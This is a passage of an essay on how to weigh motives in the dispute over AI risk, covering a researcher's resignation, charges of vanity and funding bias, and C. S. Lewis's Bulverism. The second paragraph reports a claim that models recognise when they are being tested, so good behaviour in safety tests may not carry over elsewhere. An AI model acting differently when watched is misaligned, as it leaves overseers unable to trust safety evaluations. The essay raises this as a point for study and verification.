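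Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he means what he says. It is much weaker evidence that he is right, partly because the companies have so many employees. If 5,000 people worked on advanced AI and the danger were imaginary, but each had a one in a thousand chance of coming to believe in it and resigning in public, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99 per cent. We would expect a public resignation like his whether or not AI was dangerous, so his alone shouldn't change our estimate of the danger much.

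His first-hand reports are more useful. He told Axios that models now know when they are being tested and think about it, which he called a daily fact of working with them. Other researchers can check this, and if it's true, a model that behaves well in a safety test may not behave well elsewhere. He also feared that the pressure to race would lead Anthropic to compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but said he hadn't seen this happen. Someone who only wanted to make the company look bad would probably have left that out.

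### Motives for accepting the danger

It would be unfair to examine the motives of doubters and assume that everyone who fears AI is simply following the evidence.

Andreessen and other critics have accused some people who warn about AI risk of vanity. An essay in Prospect, written after Coxon resigned, argues that the technology industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, and now seems to believe it. According to one optimistic chain of argument in the podcast study, the fear comes from men in science who are used to being the cleverest person in the room and feel threatened by a cleverer machine.

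The charge may be partly right, since an engineer whose work might destroy humanity has a more important job than one whose work might improve a search engine. But it fits some believers much better than others, and it doesn't explain why so many of their equally clever colleagues aren't afraid. The essay also says that the real answer to the warnings is about "the framing" rather than the numbers or probabilities. That leaves open whether the probability is high, which is what a frightened reader most wants to know.

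Funding can influence people's views too. A researcher at a charity that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would be in an awkward position if she discovered that there was no such risk. Her salary is probably smaller than an OpenAI engineer's, but she may depend on it just as much. People who have resigned from good jobs, or told their families that the world may end, would also find it painful to learn that they were wrong.

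Some people want AI development slowed for reasons other than AI risk. Axios notes that the campaign for a slowdown used to be led by AI sceptics, academics and people who opposed data centres near their homes. Someone who has spent a year fighting a data centre over its noise and electricity use may welcome the argument that it could also contribute to human extinction, which would be a case of what Kafka and colleagues call solution attraction. Writers and artists, whose work AI can imitate, might also favour a halt. In the podcast study, the odds that a guest from the arts or media would be pessimistic rather than optimistic were about one and a half times those for an academic, though this difference could be due to chance.

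Two people who distrust technology companies equally may disagree completely about the danger of AI. Distrust could make one readier to believe that the companies are about to kill everyone, and the other more suspicious of warnings about extinction. The Prospect essay is very hostile to the companies and treats those warnings as one of the ways they hold on to power. It quotes Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy at University College London, who fears that rules built around a "future fantasy" would distract us from governing the technology we already have.

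### Why a motive doesn't refute a claim

In the 1940s C. S. Lewis coined the word *Bulverism* for the habit of assuming that someone is wrong and explaining how they came to be so silly, without first proving them wrong. He named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who discovers the habit as a small boy. To show what is wrong with it, Lewis gave the example of a man who works out that he has a large balance at the bank. If you suspect him of wishful thinking, you have to check the sum, because you can't settle the matter by studying his psychology. Whether he wanted to be rich may be of interest, but only if the sum is wrong.

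Both sides in the dispute over AI risk are tempted to explain their opponents' motives instead of checking their arguments. Those who believe AI is dangerous say that doubters can't face a halt to its development, and doubters say that believers are vain or in a cult. These explanations would be useful if we already knew which side was mistaken, but we don't. They can both be true without settling whether AI is dangerous.

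Motives matter when we have to take someone's word for something, as with the engineer's flood warning. But if a company publishes its safety tests and others can repeat them, we don't need to trust its executives.

Discounting testimony also has to be even-handed. A reader who ignores every warning from people with a motive to exaggerate, but accepts every reassurance from people with shares in AI, will end up believing that AI is safe whether or not it is. If he ignores both groups, he is left with his original opinion and whatever evidence he can examine for himself. There is more of this evidence than there used to be. For example, whether a model can tell that it is being tested doesn't depend on the motives of the people giving warnings or reassurances.
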